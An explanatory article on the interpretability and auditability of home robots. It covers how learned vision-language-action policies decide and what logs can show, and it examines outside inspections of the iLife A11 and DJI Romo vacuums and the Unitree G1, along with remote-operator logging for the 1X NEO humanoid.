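# Interpretability and Auditability of Home Robots

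## How a home robot decides, and what inspecting it means

A home robot is a machine that senses, moves and acts in a private household. Home robots range from disc-shaped vacuums, on sale for more than twenty years, to humanoids with two arms and cameras in their heads. Older machines follow rules that engineers wrote. Many newer ones use a *policy*, a function learned from examples that turns sensor readings and people's instructions into movements. Nobody wrote the policy line by line, so when the robot does something odd or harmful, there may be no line of code that explains it. Interpretability researchers study how the policy's internal computation produces behaviour. Engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers work on auditability, meaning the records and access that let someone other than the maker check what a robot did.

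In early October 2026, the typical home robot is still a vacuum, and humanoids are mostly in pre-order or pilots. The best-known home humanoid is NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Its American maker, 1X (2026), announced on 30 April that full-scale production had begun in Hayward, California, and that it planned to ship to its first customers this year. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, from this autumn, still lists NEO as a pre-order with a refundable $200 deposit. Customers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. UniX AI has begun commercial deliveries of a humanoid called Panther, reportedly at 100 a month, though SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here* gives no source for that figure. Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning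 humanoid robot butlers* reported that GigaAI plans to sell its wheeled, two-armed SeeLight S1 in Chinese stores from June 2027 for about $15,000, after pilots in employees' homes.

None of these machines is close to dependable. Figure, a Californian maker, reported on 17 September that its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes it had not been trained in. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Those are Figure's own numbers, and people might want to know what went wrong in the 44% of trials that Helix 2.5 did not complete.

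### A vacuum goes around a chair

A vacuum that maps its rooms divides the floor into a grid of small squares and stores the probability that each square is occupied. A laser measures distances many times a second. If someone moves a chair, the beam may bounce off a leg where the map showed open floor. Each such hit multiplies the odds that the square is occupied, say by 7/3. A square that starts at 50% then rises to 70%, 84% and 93% over three hits. If the engineers set the threshold at 90%, the software marks the square as an obstacle after the third hit. The planner, a search routine that scores and compares routes, then rejects the straight route, and the vacuum steers left.

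An engineer can explain why the robot went left by citing a square, a probability and a time. She can test that explanation by deleting the square and running the planner again to see whether it returns to a straight path. The numbers here are invented, but the method is the textbook one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking et al., 2025) argues that methods for interpreting learned robot models fall far short of classical pipelines, which rest on explicit models of joint geometry, forces and control. Many current vacuums combine classical planning with a learned camera model that tells cables from furniture, and the engineer has no rule to read for that part.

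### A learned model reaches for a plate

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one in enough detail to follow a single decision. The paper's team at Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models for robots, tested the model on two-armed wheeled robots, including in three real homes that were not in the training data.

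Suppose the instruction is "put the dishes in the sink".

1. The model receives images from four cameras, together with the robot's joint angles, gripper positions, torso height and base speed.
2. It outputs a short piece of text, the subtask: "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller part of the network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a short trajectory. Its inputs are the subtask, the robot's state and three of the four cameras.
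4. Fifty times a second the robot receives target positions for arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the base. Simple controllers push the motors towards those targets, with no separate trajectory planning or collision detection in between.

In symbols, with $o$ for the observations, $\ell$ for the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask and $a$ for the actions:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \cdot \pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

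The instruction $\ell$ appears only in the right-hand factor. It shapes the subtask, and the movement then depends only on the subtask and the observations. This helps an inspector, because the subtask is a real cause of the movement and anyone can read it. But the subtask doesn't explain every detail of the movement. If the gripper approaches a plate from the right and knocks over a glass, "pick up the plate" doesn't explain the direction, since it fits an approach from either side. The explanation lies in the *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while processing one input, and in the random noise at the start, so an inspector has no grid square to delete.

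Newer designs spread one decision over more parts. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later Physical Intelligence model with about five billion parameters. The subtask can come from a learned model or a human supervisor. A separate network, built from a 14-billion-parameter image generator, can supply pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The VLA receives these along with up to six past frames per camera, a target duration, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a flag for mistakes. The last three inputs exist because the training data include clumsy and failed attempts, labelled as such. At runtime, the team always sets the quality to 5 and the flag to no mistakes, and sets the duration at the 15th percentile for the task, which is faster than most of the training examples. A log of only the owner's sentence would therefore omit most of the model's input.

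### Five terms that come apart

*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can find out how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. An *explanation* is an account of why the robot did a particular thing, and it is *faithful* if it gives the actual cause rather than just a plausible one. A *log* is a time-stamped record of a robot's sensor readings, computations, commands received and actions. An *audit trail* is a log kept so that a later reader can check that it is complete and unaltered. *Auditability* means that someone other than the maker can check claims about a robot's behaviour against evidence.

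A product can have one of these properties without the others. The vacuum above is very interpretable, but if it overwrites its map on every run and keeps no log, nobody can establish the following week why it swung left on Tuesday. A VLA robot that stores every frame and motor command has an excellent log, yet an engineer could read all of it without learning why the gripper came from the right.

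If that log is an ordinary file on the maker's server, any employee with the right password can delete ten seconds of it, so it is not an audit trail. The standard fix is to give each entry a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on all earlier entries, and to store the latest fingerprint with someone else, which makes deletions detectable. The log still doesn't record why the robot acted as it did, and outsiders can't audit it if only the maker can decrypt it.

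A robot's explanation of an action may not be based on what caused the action. For example, a robot might say it moved a glass because the glass stood near the edge. If a language model generated that sentence without access to the activations that produced the movement, the explanation is a guess phrased in the first person, and nobody can check it without a log.

A robot can also be auditable without being interpretable. Suppose a maker claims that its robot's arm stops within half a second of touching someone. A test laboratory can check this by pressing a force sensor against the arm two hundred times, without knowing how the network works. For many safety questions this is the better approach, because methods for measuring behaviour are well established, while methods for interpreting networks are still immature. Such tests are much less useful for explaining why a particular accident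 happened.

### Why inspection is hard

Anyone who has the file can read a network's weights, but they reveal almost nothing about how it decides. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) looked for recognisable patterns in the activations of π0.5 and another VLA. Most of the patterns they extracted corresponded to memorised sequences from specific training demonstrations, and a smaller share corresponded to general concepts such as grasping. If this carries over to products, a home robot may sometimes reach somewhere because a demonstrator did so in a training recording that the owner will never see.

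Guo Renjie, who runs the robotics company Zeroth, told Fast Company that a robot at home faces "an environment that changes every day". The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists natural language, a vast range of unseen objects, and long tasks with many steps among the things household robots must handle. It also describes VLAs as more autonomous and efficient than conventional modular pipelines, which is presumably why makers accept the loss of readable rules. The robots in the π0.7 experiments compute 50 steps at a time and carry out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newly computed set. At 50 steps a second, ten minutes of tidying involves between 1,200 and 2,000 decisions about what to do next, and a harmful movement may build up over several of them.

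Inspecting a home robot's decisions also depends on where the computation happens. 1X advertises an onboard Nvidia computer that handles perception, reasoning and decision-making "without heavy cloud computing", which leaves room for some cloud computing. If any part of a decision runs on a remote server, part of the evidence stays there, and a slow connection could cause an accident.

Makers send software updates over the internet, and a legitimate update can overwrite the model whose behaviour someone wants to examine. 1X plans to replace NEO's model as it improves, and according to SMARTmania, each session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely helps to improve it. *Replay*, which means running the same model version again on recorded inputs to reproduce a past decision, is impossible if nobody kept that version.

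Trade secrecy limits what outsiders know even before an accident. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a scoping review from the University of Szeged, is a fair measure of the public literature. It started from 3,973 database records, kept 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 (50 of them from 2025), and sorted these into physical safety, cybersecurity and software robustness, standards and regulation, and ethical and social questions. Physical safety, which includes avoiding collisions, softening them and handling falls, has the largest share of the studies, while cybersecurity and standards have the smallest. Reconstructing why a robot acted is not one of the four categories, although the review concludes that the AI system planning a robot's motions must be auditable. The review also acknowledges that much corporate safety research is proprietary or unpublished,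 so its findings describe public science and not necessarily the state of the industry. 1X or Figure may have excellent internal tools for reconstructing a robot's decisions, but outsiders can't tell from the journals.

Finally, the maker usually designs the log, chooses how long to keep it and runs the servers that store it. In a dispute about harm, the maker would therefore control the evidence while also having the most to lose.

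### A kettle on the table

An invented incident illustrates these difficulties. A household owns a humanoid robot that runs a VLA. A visitor is sitting at the kitchen table when the owner tells the robot to clear it. The robot carries two cups to the sink, comes back, reaches across the table and tips a kettle of hot water onto the visitor.

Very different explanations fit those facts. The robot's own arm may have blocked the camera's view of the kettle. The subtask may have been "pick up the kettle", and the robot gripped it badly. The subtask may instead have been "pick up the cup", and the forearm hit the kettle on the way, in a system that (like π0.5) has no separate collision check. Or a remote operator may have been moving the arm. A witness's account that the robot "went for the kettle" is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The review *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots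 in Everyday Life* notes that people tend to attribute intention to robots even when they know the behaviour is preprogrammed.

Six parties might want to inspect this robot, and one file will not serve them all.

- The **owner** needs a plain answer quickly, mainly to decide whether to switch the machine off, and access to the records of a robot in their own kitchen.
- The visitor is a **bystander**, a person in the home who neither bought nor commands the robot. She has no account with the maker and accepted no terms. Her first need is to learn that a record exists and to have someone preserve it. She also appears in the footage, so she has reasons to limit who watches it.
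- An **independent researcher** needs a robot or a copy of the model to experiment on, and the freedom to publish. One accident is of little use to her compared with a thousand controlled trials.
- An **accident investigator** needs raw, synchronised data and the exact software, frozen as it was. Records that are comparable between makers help as well. The Szeged review cites an analysis of 303 accident reports that found seven recurring patterns, among them "unexpected activation", and nobody can do such work on incompatible files.
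- A **regulator** looks past the one kitchen: how many robots run this version, have others spilled things, does the product need a recall?
- A **court** has to decide who answers for the injury, so it needs evidence that both sides can examine and challenge. It may never need to know what happened inside the network if other evidence proves a defect.

Their questions overlap more than their needs do, and five of them keep returning.

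| Question | Evidence it needs | What can remain open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the robot see? | Frames from every camera for the seconds before the spill, with joint positions, on one clock | A kettle in the image may have had no effect on the movement |
| Which instruction was it following? | The owner's words, the subtask, any generated goal images, and settings such as target duration | The recorded instruction may not have driven the movement |
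| Which model version ran? | A fingerprint of the weights in the log, and a stored copy of those weights | A matching version name does not prove matching weights |
| Was a person driving? | Connection records from both the robot and the operator's side | Control may have changed hands in the middle of the task |
| Would it happen again? | The same model, the recorded inputs and many fresh trials | Rare failures can escape hundreds of trials |

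Ai and colleagues warn that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene during training, the resulting model will often ignore language in that scene and repeat the behavior it learned. The log would then correctly record the instruction "Clear the table", but the instruction wouldn't explain what the robot did.

The hardest of the five questions is whether it would happen again. Replay can reproduce a single decision if the log also includes the random noise. It can't reproduce the whole episode, because once the replayed arm moves differently, the recorded images no longer match what the cameras would have captured. If the stored model, given the stored inputs and noise, doesn't produce the recorded command, the hardware may be faulty. The Szeged review describes an experiment in which researchers exposed a chip running learned control policies to neutrons, causing faults that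 included wrong velocities and positions.

To learn about more than one decision, investigators have to recreate the table, in simulation or with a real kettle of cold water, and run the task many times. Even after 300 independent runs without a spill, the 95% upper bound on the spill rate in that scene is about 1%, so a robot that faces such a table once a day could still tip the kettle three or four times a year.

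## Robots inspected from outside: two vacuum cleaners and a humanoid

People who can't get the maker's records can still examine the robot. *Network inspection* means watching the traffic between a robot and the internet, usually from the home router. This shows which servers the robot contacts, when, and how much data it sends, but encryption normally hides the contents. *Firmware inspection* means copying and reading the software stored on the robot, along with any logs it keeps. That usually requires opening the robot or finding a security flaw in it.

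Two vacuum owners and a security company have inspected home robots without the makers' help and found things that ordinary owners had no way of knowing. In each case, the inspector or a journalist then claimed more than the evidence supports.

### An iLife A11 that would not start

Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* retells the story of Harishankar Narayanan, a programmer who owned an iLife A11, a vacuum that cost about $300 and maps rooms with a laser. He monitored its network traffic and saw it constantly sending logs and telemetry (automatic reports on its condition and use) to the manufacturer. He had not agreed to this, so he blocked the telemetry servers on his home network but left the software update servers open. The vacuum worked for a while and then would no longer turn on.

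He sent it to the service centre, where technicians switched it on and found nothing wrong. Back home it ran for a few days and stopped working again. After several rounds the centre turned him away because the warranty had run out, and he took the vacuum apart. A debugging interface with no password gave him full control of the operating system. He found that something had changed a start-up script, the list of commands the vacuum runs when it powers up. A log line from 29 February 2024 also recorded a remote event at the time the vacuum had stopped working. He reversed the change and restarted the vacuum, and it ran.

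That repair is the best evidence in the story. Narayanan changed one thing and the vacuum's behaviour changed, as when the engineer deletes a grid square and reruns the planner. The altered script very probably kept the vacuum from starting, but the repair doesn't show who or what altered it, or why.

Narayanan wrote that "someone—or something" had issued a kill command, and he left open whether it was a punishment or automated enforcement. Tom's Hardware called the log entry "clearly a kill command". It also reported that the vacuum uploaded its map of the home, a detail that is not in Narayanan's own post, and its article includes no comment from iLife.

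An employee singling out one customer seems the least likely explanation. In frontpage's copy of a Hacker News discussion, one reader suggested a simple rule that disables a vacuum if it fails to reach the server for some number of days, which fits the delay before each failure. Other products have such rules. In a forum thread by Garbi, *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me*, which takes its title from Narayanan's post, a commenter said his security cameras stopped connecting to their recorder about 30 days after he cut them off from the internet. Unlike the vacuum, the system displayed a reason: he had to go online so that it could authenticate the cameras.

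If the rule ran on the vacuum, nobody needed to send a command, and the log line must mean something else. If it ran on the maker's servers, the command must have come in through a connection that Narayanan had left open, such as the one for updates. A recording of the network traffic from that minute would help decide between the two.

The log line may record a button press on a handheld remote control rather than anything sent over the internet. The A11 comes with such a remote, according to Home Assistant Guide's *First impression review of the ILIFE A11 robot vacuum*, and "remote event" would be a natural label for a button press. Someone whose vacuum has just stopped might well press buttons on the remote, which would also explain the matching time.

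An ordinary fault is possible but fits the facts less well. A botched update could have damaged the script, and the technicians' firmware reset would have repaired it each time. Badly written software tends to fail on the 29th of February, but a leap-day bug wouldn't come back after every repair.

The comparison with the service centre is weaker than it looks because the technicians reset the firmware, used an open network, and presumably ran the vacuum for only minutes, while the failure took days to appear. A better test would have been to unblock the telemetry servers at home, change nothing else, and wait a few weeks.

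Narayanan's evidence includes the altered script and the repeated failures as well as the log line, so one person replying to Jonathan Corbet, who had shared the post, was too harsh in objecting that everything depends on how that single line is interpreted. An automated rule is the most plausible explanation, but Narayanan hasn't proved it. Such a rule would still be deliberate in one sense, because somebody would have decided that vacuums which stop reporting should stop working. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that a maker might want telemetry to check that its robots are operating safely, so the motive needn't be data collection.

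An owner who wants the server's record of a remote command may not know which company ran the server. 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him* names the vacuum's manufacturer as Zhiyi (Zhongshan) Technology Company. Narayanan, writing as codetiger, identifies the hardware in *VacuumRobot* as 3irobotix's CRL-200S. According to Valetudo's *Supported Robots*, a list of vacuums that can run independent replacement software, the same hardware is inside a Xiaomi vacuum that uses cloud software from another company, Viomi.

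### One token for 7,000 DJI Romos

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted a digital token meant to prove that he owned his machine. But the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). He could watch live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

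DroneXL (2026) traced the flaw to the server that relays messages between the vacuums and DJI's cloud. The server checked that a client was genuine but not which vacuums it was allowed to receive messages from, so Azdoufal didn't need a stolen password.

This evidence is stronger than the A11's because a reporter from The Verge saw it too. According to the extract in Briefly's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, the reporter watched a live demonstration in which thousands of vacuums reported in. The number of vacuums and their locations are less certain. Azdoufal counted between 6,700 and 7,000 machines, according to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*. That count leaves out any vacuum that was offline, but a later article, DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), treats the 7,000 as every Romo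 on the network. The homes' locations were rough guesses from internet addresses.

Accounts also differ on whether he could steer other people's machines. Despite its headline, Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* lists video, audio, maps and status data he could get from them. The OECD's incident entry, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), includes unauthorised remote control, but its summary is AI-generated.

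DJI told DroneDJ (2026) that it found the flaw itself during a routine internal review in late January, before two independent researchers reported it, and that the flaw also affected some DJI power stations. DJI says it fixed the server in early February, before the story became public. But when the first reports appeared, TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* said the flaw was not fully fixed and DJI was still patching it. Azdoufal found his access blocked by 24 February, according to Particle.news' *DJI Patches Flaw After Researcher Accesses Thousands of Romo Robot Vacuums*. DJI has since confirmed to journalists that it fixed another flaw, involving the vacuum's security PIN, by late February, and that it paid an unnamed researcher $30,000 for a single discovery. Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email.

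These dates are compatible if DJI closed the largest hole first and the others over the following weeks. Outsiders can confirm only the last part of this timeline, because Azdoufal tried his access and it no longer worked. The evidence for the January discovery is in DJI's internal records. Romo owners would most like to know whether anyone used the flaw before Azdoufal did. He could tell that the flaw existed, but only DJI's server access logs, if the company kept them, could show who had already used it.

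A flaw like this also weakens the logs as evidence about the robot. Suppose a Romo had knocked over a lamp in January and its log recorded a command sent with valid owner credentials. If strangers could obtain the owner's authority, that entry wouldn't prove the owner sent it.

### What the Unitree G1 sent, and what it could have sent

The third robot, the G1, is a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree and is more common in laboratories than in homes. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes an inspection by the security company Alias Robotics. He took the G1 apart, copied its file system, and watched its programs run. He also recorded outgoing messages inside the robot just before it encrypted them, which let him read contents that nobody could have seen by watching from a router.

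On 9 September 2025 he recorded for ten minutes. The robot was set to send a status report every 300 seconds, and it had connections open to two servers that he places in China. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes long and contained:

- the voltage, temperature and charge of the battery
- the robot's tilt and heading
- the position and temperature of its joint motors
- a list of its programs, with their status
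- processor and memory use

The connections opened within five seconds of start-up. He found no privacy policy, no request for consent, no way to opt out, and no light or sound to show that the robot was recording or transmitting.

These observations are enough for a serious complaint about consent, but the report's larger claims need more care. Its abstract lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted to external servers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the same work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) concede that their limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm this". They did find that the G1 captures sound continuously, passes it between its own programs, and carries software for streaming video to the cloud. The robot could therefore send out sound and pictures, but the team did not observe it doing so.

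The report's numbers support the modest reading. In ten minutes Mayoral-Vilches counted 187,378 bytes going to the first server and 27,301 to the second, or about 3 kilobits a second in total. He also gives "delivery rates" of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second and describes the transmission as continuous. But at 1.03 megabits a second, the first server would have received about 77 megabytes, roughly 400 times what he counted. The higher figure probably describes how fast the connection moved data in short bursts. The difference matters because a megabit a second is enough to send video, while 3 kilobits is far too little.

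At most three status reports fit into ten minutes, and three of them add up to less than 15 kilobytes. Most of the counted bytes were therefore something else, perhaps partly the overhead of keeping the connections open. The count also leaves out the robot's chat program, which has its own connection to another server. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that this connection could carry transcripts of conversations.

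The report calls the G1 a "trojan horse" and treats the telemetry as covert surveillance. But a maker would also collect battery voltages and motor temperatures to spot failing parts, and a recording of network traffic doesn't show which purpose the data serves. The shorter paper ends by recommending AI-driven defences of the kind that Alias Robotics develops, so the company had a commercial interest in an alarming result. Another laboratory with a G1 could repeat the measurements, so that interest isn't a reason to dismiss them. The team reported its findings to Unitree before publication.

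The team also found ordinary security holes. The worst was in the Bluetooth process that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. Someone within radio range could exploit it to take full control of a G1 or several other Unitree models.

### What these methods could tell the household with the kettle

Suppose the owner of the robot that tipped the kettle hired one of these inspectors the next morning. Network inspection would come too late for the accident, because it only captures traffic after recording starts. It could still show what the robot normally sends, how often and to whom, which the household could use to check what the maker discloses. If the robot sends its joint positions every five minutes, but the maker produces none when the owner requests them under whatever legal right the owner has, the household knows that something is missing.

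Firmware inspection could reveal more, since a copy of the robot's storage might include the software version, the file of model weights, and a local log with the times of remote commands or connections. The inspector has to make the copy before the next update or before the log is overwritten. Narayanan may have been lucky that the vacuum wouldn't start, because it couldn't overwrite its log.

Neither method would explain why the arm went where it did. The G1's status report includes the position of each joint at one instant, and whether the program that controls movement is running. A robot running π0.5 receives fifty commands a second, so it would get 15,000 between two such reports. The G1's internal traffic is much richer, with continuous streams from the cameras, laser scanner and joints, but even a full recording of it would not explain the arm's movement.

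The weights file is more promising, because researchers could study a copied model as Swann and colleagues studied π0.5. If the robot stores its model, an exact copy might therefore be the most useful thing an outside inspector could provide.

The three inspectors asked where data went, who could give commands and why a machine had stopped working, rather than why a robot moved as it did. Conventional software determines the answers to all three questions, and the inspectors' methods work well on questions of this kind. Some of these matter after an accident, including whether a remote connection existed. When applied to a learned policy, the same methods can supply material for an explanation, but someone else has to work out the explanation from it.

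### The skill it takes

Very few owners could do any of this. According to his repository, Narayanan identified the chips on the circuit board, traced the connectors, and decoded the messages that pass between the laser, the main processor and the motor controller. He then wrote about 3,000 lines of replacement control software, and he still lists the full table of motor-controller commands as unfinished.

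Lichtenberg argues that AI coding assistants make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. Azdoufal's hobby project is a fair example, although he was already a software engineer. Alias Robotics ran an AI agent on the G1 itself, which mapped the robot's connections and listed weaknesses in Unitree's servers, but the team did not exploit them. If such tools keep improving, an owner may soon be able to ask one what their robot is sending and get a decent answer, but a burglar could use one to ask about the same robot.

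### Letting owners in and keeping intruders out

Narayanan could repair his A11 vacuum through its debugging interface because the interface had no password. A lodger, a thief or the next buyer could have used it just as easily. Many of the vacuums that can run Valetudo, software that works without the maker's cloud, are similarly exposed, because installing it usually depends on a gap in the maker's protection. Valetudo's entry for one small model notes that it lacks secure boot, a check that the machine runs only software its maker has signed. A maker who follows standard security advice and adds this check shuts out the owner as well as intruders.

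On the G1, a more advanced case, a supervisor program restarts the telemetry program if an owner stops it. Encryption keeps the owner from changing the server addresses, and other defences block attempts to watch the programs as they run. Mayoral-Vilches takes this as a sign that Unitree anticipated and actively prevented attempts to switch off surveillance. But the design alone doesn't show Unitree's motive, because restarting failed programs and encrypting settings are also normal ways to make a robot reliable and hard to hijack. His own report gives the G1's security a B+ and praises the encryption.

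The G1 streams data from its cameras, microphones and joints over the local network without encryption, so anyone on that network can read it. This is a serious privacy flaw, but it is also the easiest way for an owner to keep a detailed log that doesn't depend on Unitree. Encrypting the streams would protect the household from eavesdroppers but would stop the owner from keeping this log, unless Unitree provided a key.

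The conflict is smaller if each key works on only one robot. Azdoufal's token was dangerous because it worked on thousands of other people's vacuums. If it had worked only on his own, he could have read his Romo's maps, video and status data without exposing anyone else's home. A maker could go further and give each owner a read-only key that works only for someone standing next to the robot.

Some of the conflict would remain. A robot's footage includes guests, children and carers, and the owner who holds the key may be the person they need protection from. An owner with more than read-only access could also edit the record before making a claim, though a tamper-evident log would make the edit detectable.

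Owners also can't use their keys to check the maker's servers, where the Romo's flaw was. DJI was right to shut Azdoufal out of other people's homes, but an outsider can only find out whether the repair works by trying to get in again. DJI's bug bounty programme pays researchers to do that, and DJI decides what the programme covers.

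## The 1X NEO: telling the robot's actions from a remote operator's

The Romo's flaw let a stranger look through the cameras of vacuums in other people's homes. 1X sells remote access as a feature of its NEO humanoid, with the owner's permission. When NEO faces a chore it can't do, a 1X employee in the United States can put on a virtual-reality headset, look through the robot's cameras and move its arms. This remote control, called *teleoperation*, makes it hard to tell after an accident whether the robot or the employee moved the arm.

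### What a buyer gets

Buyers who pay the full $20,000 get their robots before subscribers do. 1X says it sold out its first year of production, over 10,000 robots, in five days, but those buyers had paid only the $200 deposit, which buys a place on a waiting list. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), buyers can get the deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order.

The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night among the things NEO does from the first day. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, a task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. 1X has disabled cooking. For other chores that NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert", the company's name for its remote operators.

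The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and the robot didn't complete any task on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. SMARTmania describes an early press test, probably the same one, in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, with a person controlling every movement. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that NEO will do most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well at first. In January the company presented a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and converts it into movements. The model took twelve seconds to compute five seconds of movement.

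The first robots from the Hayward factory went to 1X's laboratory and to employees' homes. SMARTmania expects some American customers to receive theirs before the end of the year. Until they do, nearly all the evidence about how NEO behaves in a home comes from 1X.

### How a remote session works

According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the owner schedules a session and can list difficult chores for the operator to do. Even at the scheduled time, the operator can't connect until the owner lets them in by voice or phone. The lights around NEO's ears then change colour until the operator disconnects. The operator can hear the home and see it through two wide-angle cameras at about an adult's eye height. AiNews' *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches*, which was written with ChatGPT's help and relays much of 1X's published FAQ, adds that the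 owner must consent to every session and can end one at any time.

The lights don't help an owner who is out, and 1X advertises chores that NEO does before the owner comes back. Unless NEO recognises who is speaking, a child or a guest might be able to approve an Expert's access by voice.

The remote operator may be the robot's owner rather than someone who works for 1X. 1X's order page, *NEO*, describes a remote control mode that lets owners pilot the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone and a VR device. Evidence that someone was operating the robot remotely therefore doesn't show that the operator was a 1X Expert.

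### Who moved the arm?

In the press test that SMARTmania describes, NEO nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher under a person's control. The operator may have leaned the robot too far, or the balancing software may have responded poorly to a reasonable reach. NEO has 75 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), 12 of them in the legs. Operators wear Quest 3 headsets. A headset and two hand controllers each report a position and an orientation, for a total of 18 numbers, plus button and stick inputs. Finger tracking would add more, but would still leave the leg joints to software.

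A person can also correct a policy while it runs. 1X writes that an Expert can "guide" NEO through a chore, and also that an Expert can "remotely supervise its actions". Guiding sounds like driving, while supervising could mean that the policy moves the robot and the person steps in when it goes wrong. A standard way to combine them is to blend their commands:

$$u_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,u_t^{\text{policy}} + \alpha_t\,u_t^{\text{person}}$$

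Here $u_t$ is the command that reaches the motors at time $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the person's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the policy would move the hand 4 cm to the left, towards a kettle, and the operator pulls it 2 cm to the right. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the hand moves 1 cm to the left. A policy running alone could have issued the same command, so no one could tell from a log of motor commands that an operator had tried to avoid the kettle. 1X may instead give control to either the policy or the person at any one time, which would be easier to log. Or the person may only choose the subtask, as a supervisor can with π0.7.

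To tell these cases apart, a log needs at least five fields:

- control mode: policy alone, person alone, a blend, or a person choosing subtasks
- operator identity: a code for the Expert, or for the owner or relative who is piloting
- handover times: the moment at which each change of control took effect
- command source: for each movement, the policy's command, the person's command and the combined one
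- approval: which account approved the session, how, for which chore, and when it ended

The handover times have to be precise. If the operator's clock and the robot's clock differ by a fifth of a second while a hand is moving at half a metre a second, an investigator could blame the operator for 10 cm of movement that the policy made. A lost connection is also a handover. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its teleoperator apparently disconnected. If a NEO loses its operator while holding a kettle, the log should show whether the policy took over or the robot stopped.

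Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, argues that 1X must be open about when a person controls the robot, but must also protect operators' anonymity. 1X could record who controlled the robot and still protect operators' privacy by identifying each operator with a code, keeping the matching names itself, and disclosing them only for a good reason, such as an injury. The family would still know that the same Expert controlled the robot on Tuesday and Thursday.

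1X probably has much of this information already, because engineers need to separate an operator's commands from the policy's to train a model on the operator's corrections. Otherwise the next model would also learn to copy the mistakes the operator was correcting. Whether an injured visitor could obtain the records depends on the law.

### Which privacy controls a household can check

1X has promised several controls besides approval and the ear lights. The Robot Report lists "no go" zones that the robot will never enter and the ability to blur people's faces. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* adds that 1X encrypts customers' data and lets them review in the app what they share. Owners can also opt out of having their data used to improve the product. Even when NEO works alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, and the company says it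 doesn't store that data.

| Stated control | What the household can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No Expert connects without approval | Unexplained video traffic at the home router | That no session runs over another connection |
| Ear lights change colour | The lights, if someone is in the room | That the lights can't stay unchanged while an Expert watches |
| The owner can end a session | Whether the robot stops | That the camera feed stops as well |
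| No-go areas | Whether NEO refuses to enter | That the cameras don't record through an open door |
| Blurred people | Only what the app shows of the Expert's view | That blurring catches everyone, and also covers stored recordings |
| Opt-out from training | The app's list of shared data | That the list is complete and 1X honours the choice |
| No storage of data sent for a task | That the robot sent something | That 1X deleted it |

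Live video would be much easier to notice in the router's traffic than the G1's status reports were. But NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi, and a session over 5G would not pass through the router, so a lack of video traffic there is only weak evidence that no remote session took place.

A visitor can check less than the owner because she has no app and may not know what the colour of the lights means, especially as the same lights also show things like battery level. Blurring is probably the control that protects her most, but it is among the hardest to verify. 1X could largely solve this by showing the Expert's view live in the owner's app, where both could see it.

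Even controls that work have limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot kept out of the bathroom can't clean it.

The promises are also stronger in 1X's publicity than in the documents that buyers accept when they pre-order. The pre-order terms describe product information on the website as a general illustration, not a warranty. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visitors, payments and job applicants, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones or remote sessions. The Terms of Sale, which buyers see only when they purchase, may make the promises binding.

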